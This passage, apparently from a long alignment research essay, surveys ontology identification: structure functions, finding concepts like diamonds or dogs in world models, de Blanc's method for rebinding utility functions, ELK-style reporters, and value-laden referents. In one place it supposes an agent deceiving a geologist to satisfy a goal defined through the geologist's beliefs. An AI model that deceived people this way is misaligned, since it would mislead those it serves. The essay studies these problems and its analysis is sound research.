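Q Home then considered a very long video of dogs. The structure function leads to programs that generate sets of videos. One such program might be a model of atomic physics, in which the dogs are stable clouds of atoms. The theory does not identify those clouds, and a measure of similarity between videos would not either. Gietelink Oldenziel called this a very good question but had no time to answer it in detail, and pointed to two papers on Vitányi's website, one of them about similarity.

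Q Home's objection is correct. The structure function depends only on each model's complexity K(S) and its number of members. Suppose one program generates a set S of videos by simulating atoms, and another generates the same set by moving dog-shaped figures around a scene. Both programs describe S, so h_x is the same whichever one an agent uses. We cannot tell from the curve whether a dog is an object in the agent's program or a pattern in its calculations.

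One could instead measure how much the model helps someone find the dogs by comparing K(d|x) with K(d|x, S), where d records which pixels show a dog in each frame. If S is a sufficient statistic, a short program computes S from x, so the two quantities are almost equal. Without a limit on running time, the model therefore adds almost nothing to the video. The designer would also have to supply d, which leaves out the dog hidden behind the sofa.

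A full answer to Q Home would need a rule for dividing a model into parts and a theorem that the same parts occur in every good model of the data. Natural latents and condensation provide this under strong conditions, but only after someone has divided the observations. In the video example, someone would have to cut the video into pieces that each contain enough evidence about dogs.

### A concept inside a simulated mind

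An atomic model at least contains the groups of atoms that are dogs. Finding diamonds is harder in the earlier example of a program that predicts AIXI's webcam by simulating a civilisation. The program could be short, since it needs only the laws of a simple universe, a rule for finding the civilisation, and a way of exchanging data with it. None of these refers to diamonds. The concept of diamond appears only late in the run, in the thoughts of the civilisation's members.

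The simulated universe may also contain its own diamonds. A search for carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours could find many of these, but they would all be the wrong diamonds. Separating structure from noise would not help, since the structural part would consist mainly of another universe's laws.

A limit on running time would exclude this program, but a milder version of the problem could remain. An agent that has to predict a geologist's notes may do best by modelling what the geologist believes. Diamonds would then appear in its model as part of the geologist's beliefs. If a designer defined the agent's goal in terms of those beliefs, the agent could achieve it by deceiving the geologist.

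### Hypotheses in a readable language

One proposed remedy is to allow only hypotheses written in a language that explicitly represents objects and causes. A simple example is a dynamic Bayesian network, which consists of variables at successive times with arrows from causes to effects. These networks can represent any Turing machine with bounded memory. A designer can refer to "the cause of a picture of a diamond" in such a network, but the phrase has no general meaning for an arbitrary program. A richer language might also sort objects into categories, so that the best hypothesis would already have a category for diamonds.

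The designer would still have to find that category. Yudkowsky, in a passage that Q Home quotes, suggested searching for it by description. The program would look for things made of six parts of each of three kinds, joined to four similar things in a tetrahedral pattern, and could repeat the search after every ontology shift. Another option is to search for the cause of diamond pictures. This could fail because an agent that can reason about distant superintelligences might conclude that one of them is probably simulating it, and the simulator could then choose what causes the pictures.

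Requiring a readable language does not by itself exclude unreadable hypotheses, because a general enough language can express an interpreter for any other language. Suppose the interpreter takes 10,000 bits and allows an opaque program that is 50,000 bits shorter than the best transparent one. The interpreter and opaque program together are still 40,000 bits shorter than the transparent program, so they are preferred on length.

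Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, argues that the interpreter would be readable. The plan is to compress a large, varied dataset into a program whose length is measured in a language people understand, such as Python. If some alien language describes the world more briefly, the program has to begin by defining that language. Ruthenis expects the shortest definition to be a chain of simple steps from familiar terms. A neural network would be a long definition, because every parameter adds to the length.

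This depends on the world having regularities that build on one another in small steps. Ruthenis cites as evidence that people understand complex things by breaking them into parts. But a program that simulates a civilisation might be short and readable in Python, and reading it would not reveal a concept that appears only when it runs. Ruthenis does require that the world model contain no dangerous simulated superintelligences, and calls making it safe "fairly nontrivial".

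The plan also requires a way to recognise the same thing in different places. A glider in the Game of Life moves across cells, so no fixed set of cells represents it. Learning a concept requires many examples of it, but finding them requires already having some concepts. Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas about how to assemble suitable examples automatically.

Q Home's own remedy starts with simple patterns in sensory data, such as patches of pixels that move slowly and smoothly. The designer then allows slightly more complicated models step by step, and follows the dog from each model to the next. Q Home argues that a program about physical dogs should have a very similar internal structure to one about dog-shaped pixels.

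Charlie Steiner objected that this assumes people and the AI share a single scale of complexity, when something simple in the AI's internal language may be complicated in ours. Q Home replied that there are many scales, but people and the AI share them all, and that one can start from properties people definitely find easy. That reply needs a proof that neighbouring models resemble each other, and the abrupt switch from a catalogue of gliders to the rule of the Game of Life casts doubt on this. Q Home has not fully formalised the proposal and does not know how to apply it directly to neural networks.

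Models with several levels might make such changes less disruptive. If an agent's model contained diamonds, atoms and nuclei, with explicit connections between them, a discovery about nuclei could leave the diamond level unchanged. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, suspected that ontology identification would require a better understanding of how to build such models from sensory data. The successive drops in a structure function may lead to one model of diamonds and another of atoms, but they don't provide the connections between them, such as which atoms make up a particular diamond.

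### Carrying a utility function to a new model

After an ontology shift, the designer or the agent has to attach the old values to the new model, a task known as rebinding. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default rule that if X turns out to consist of Y, you should value Y as you valued X. For example, someone who valued warmth should not despair on learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles. This rule about what to value presupposes that somebody has already identified which Y corresponds to X.

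De Blanc proposed a way to find the correspondence for models with finitely many hidden states. At each step, the agent chooses an action, the model moves to a new state with certain probabilities, and the agent receives a sensor signal that depends on that state. Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the tables of transition probabilities for action x in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ be the tables of sensor probabilities.

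The method looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. If U is the old utility function, the new utility of a state is the average of U over that distribution. A second map ψ goes from old states to new ones. A good pair of maps should allow each model to simulate the other:

1. Start from a state in the new model and use φ to translate it into the old one.
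2. Use the old model to predict the effect of an action.
3. Translate the prediction back with ψ.
4. Compare it with the new model's own prediction.

The same test runs in the other direction, and the two models should also predict the same sensor signals. De Blanc chooses φ and ψ to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

Here D adds up Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how many extra bits it takes to encode one distribution's outcomes with a code designed for another. (The printed formula has an extra factor in each sensor term that makes the dimensions of the tables disagree. This version follows the paper's verbal description.)

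In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four locations. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that there are five locations. A search from random starting points found several local optima, and the best of ten runs matched each new end to the corresponding old end. It matched the new second and fourth locations to the old second and third, and split the new middle location almost equally between those two. The new utility is therefore 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as one would hope.

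De Blanc called the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models. A model with twenty independent yes-or-no facts has about a million states, so a map between two such models has about a trillion entries. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. In a forum thread, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thought it was premature to look for specific algorithms when so many philosophical questions were open. Another asked why the method used this divergence, which is not symmetric. The asymmetry matters less for the total, which stays the same when the two models are swapped along with their maps.

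Another limit is that the method uses only the models' structure. If two objects in the old model behave identically and look the same to the sensors, swapping them does not change the quantity the method minimises. An agent that valued one of them would have no basis for deciding which object in the new model should inherit the value. The method also has to match every new state to old ones, even when the old model had nothing like it. For example, an agent that once believed minds were indivisible would have to match a person with brain damage to some mixture of intact minds.

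Colthurst (2013) raised a different problem. Suppose an agent wants to be as far as possible along a line of ten positions, then discovers that the line has a hundred. If each old position corresponds to ten new ones, the new utility jumps once every ten positions, although a steady rise seems more natural. A commenter replied that φ assigns probabilities, so the new utility can rise smoothly.

Colthurst's broader point still holds after this correction. Many utility functions on the new model agree on average with the old utility function, and choosing among them requires preferences about what one's preferences should be like. Colthurst suggested favouring smooth, symmetrical and simple functions, but these criteria may not be enough to determine the choice. For example, if an agent avoids risks with one resource and then discovers another, its old utility function does not determine how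 cautious it should be with the new resource.

The difficult step is different in other proposals. *REPL's and ELK* also composes a human's utility function with a map from the machine's states to the human's, but the map is learned. Soares suggested keeping the examples people had labelled and reinterpreting them whenever the model improved. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) makes utility a special variable in every causal model an agent considers, and suggests that the agent can always observe it. That works for an agent that knows how well off it is, but a designer relying on this variable would face the same problem as with a reward signal.

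### Can a machine extend a concept safely?

*Implications of automated ontology identification* argues that a designer cannot always avoid these choices by teaching the system concepts from factual examples and leaving values to people. Its main example is a vault that contains a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the cameras will show if the vault's controller carries out a plan. A second program, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

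People can label only easy cases. Suppose an automatic method uses these labels to find a reporter that never answers yes when the truth is no, and that correctly answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set. One could then add the newly solved cases to the easy set, train another predictor, and repeat. Combining two such reporters gives another that never wrongly answers yes. If a suitable predictor always exists, the process can stop only once every case is answered.

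Some of those cases would be so strange that people would have to revise their concepts. *Implications* compares a diamond and a pet dog after a procedure that turns each into its mirror image. The diamond is as good as before, but the dog, though it seems healthy, will starve because it can no longer digest any food on Earth. Treating these cases differently requires knowing what people want from diamonds and dogs, yet the examples contained only factual questions. Knowing when to stop extending a concept seems to require the same knowledge.

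Critics attacked several steps:

- An endless series of improvements need not reach every case. A method could solve essays with one more blank space at the end in each round and never reach a difficult essay. The reply granted that the argument may need a stronger guarantee, such as solving a certain share of the remaining cases.
- Repetition cannot extract more information than the original examples contain. The reply was that they might contain enough, in which case the rounds would merely be steps in one long calculation.
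- A reporter could become less confident as it moved away from the examples, which would remove the paradox. The reply accepted this.
- A reporter could answer "ambiguous" when a diamond had been taken apart and reassembled, and a planner could choose only plans with a clear answer. The mirror-image dog was meant to show that recognising such cases is itself difficult.

*Implications* makes a good case against demanding perfect safety and unlimited extension from a few factual examples, though it does not claim a formal proof that this is impossible. A reporter could still handle many unfamiliar but unambiguous cases and decline to answer the rest, which might be enough to protect a diamond.

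### When choosing the referent is a value judgment

More knowledge would not remove the ambiguity in some cases. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon, but it eventually decays into nitrogen. An agent that discovers neutrons has to decide whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as diamond. Yudkowsky's definition of the diamond maximizer's goal includes it, but the search pattern of six parts of each kind would exclude it because each atom has two extra neutrons. Both definitions are short, and they agree on almost all the diamond that people have seen, so neither compression nor prediction gives much reason to prefer one. The difference could matter if an agent began manufacturing carbon on a large scale.

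Chimpanzees raise the same difficulty for the concept of a person. Their brains resemble ours, but they have smaller frontal cortices and no recursive language. Two people could agree on every fact about chimpanzee brains and still disagree about how much chimpanzees matter. Redefining "person" in terms of brain regions would implicitly settle that disagreement, and we could easily overlook that this was a moral decision.

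Arbital gives a simpler case, in which people value warmth and then learn that chilli peppers and fireplaces are warm in physically different ways. They might go on valuing both kinds of warmth, or the discovery might change how they feel about one of them. Consistency does not decide such questions, because an agent that stops valuing warmth is as consistent as one that values moving particles.

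The agent can ask its programmers only if its concept of a programmer also still applies after the shift. If its instructions describe programmers as made of carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, it may not know whom to ask.

Values can also affect which concepts an agent needs. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) argues that an ontology is good only relative to one's values. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes someone who gets a flat tyre while cycling to meet a friend. The bicycle was a means of transport and is now something to repair, so different properties of it matter. A division based only on the data can't reflect this change of goal. A designer could still use the data to find candidate concepts, then ask people which ones to use.

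### One particular person

People also value things that the split treats as noise. In Vereshchagin and Vitányi's example of a picture of rain, the receiver can place the drops at random and get a picture as good as the original. If the picture shows a friend, replacing her with another typical person loses what mattered, even though it keeps the structure. Her memories and most of what distinguishes her from other people have no short description, so they count as noise.

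Some of this information is shared across photographs, letters and other people's memories, so a natural latent could include it. But she may have memories she has never told anyone about, and someone who cares about her would not want those replaced either.

The forum discussion of Q Home's proposal raised the same question. The commenter TsviBT argued that friendship refers to another mind that one never fully understands, and that this mind's ability to surprise is part of the point of friendship. Q Home replied that someone may not understand a pseudorandom number generator's current state and still want to preserve its algorithm, whatever it is. In the same way, one can care about a friend through properties one does understand.

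This reply explains how a value can be simple even when the thing it refers to is complex. In a model that already lists everyone alive, about 33 bits are enough to pick out one person among eight billion. But protecting that person means preserving vastly more bits, which nobody needs to have read. A designer would therefore need both parts of the two-part code, the model and the noise.

The 33 bits would also have to keep referring to the same person after an ontology shift. Ruthenis treats a mind that moves from neurons to a computer as the same object, and wants a world model to recognise it as such. Someone who thinks the friend died in the transfer would want the reference to end there. Two people could agree about every physical detail of the transfer and still disagree about whether the friend survived it.
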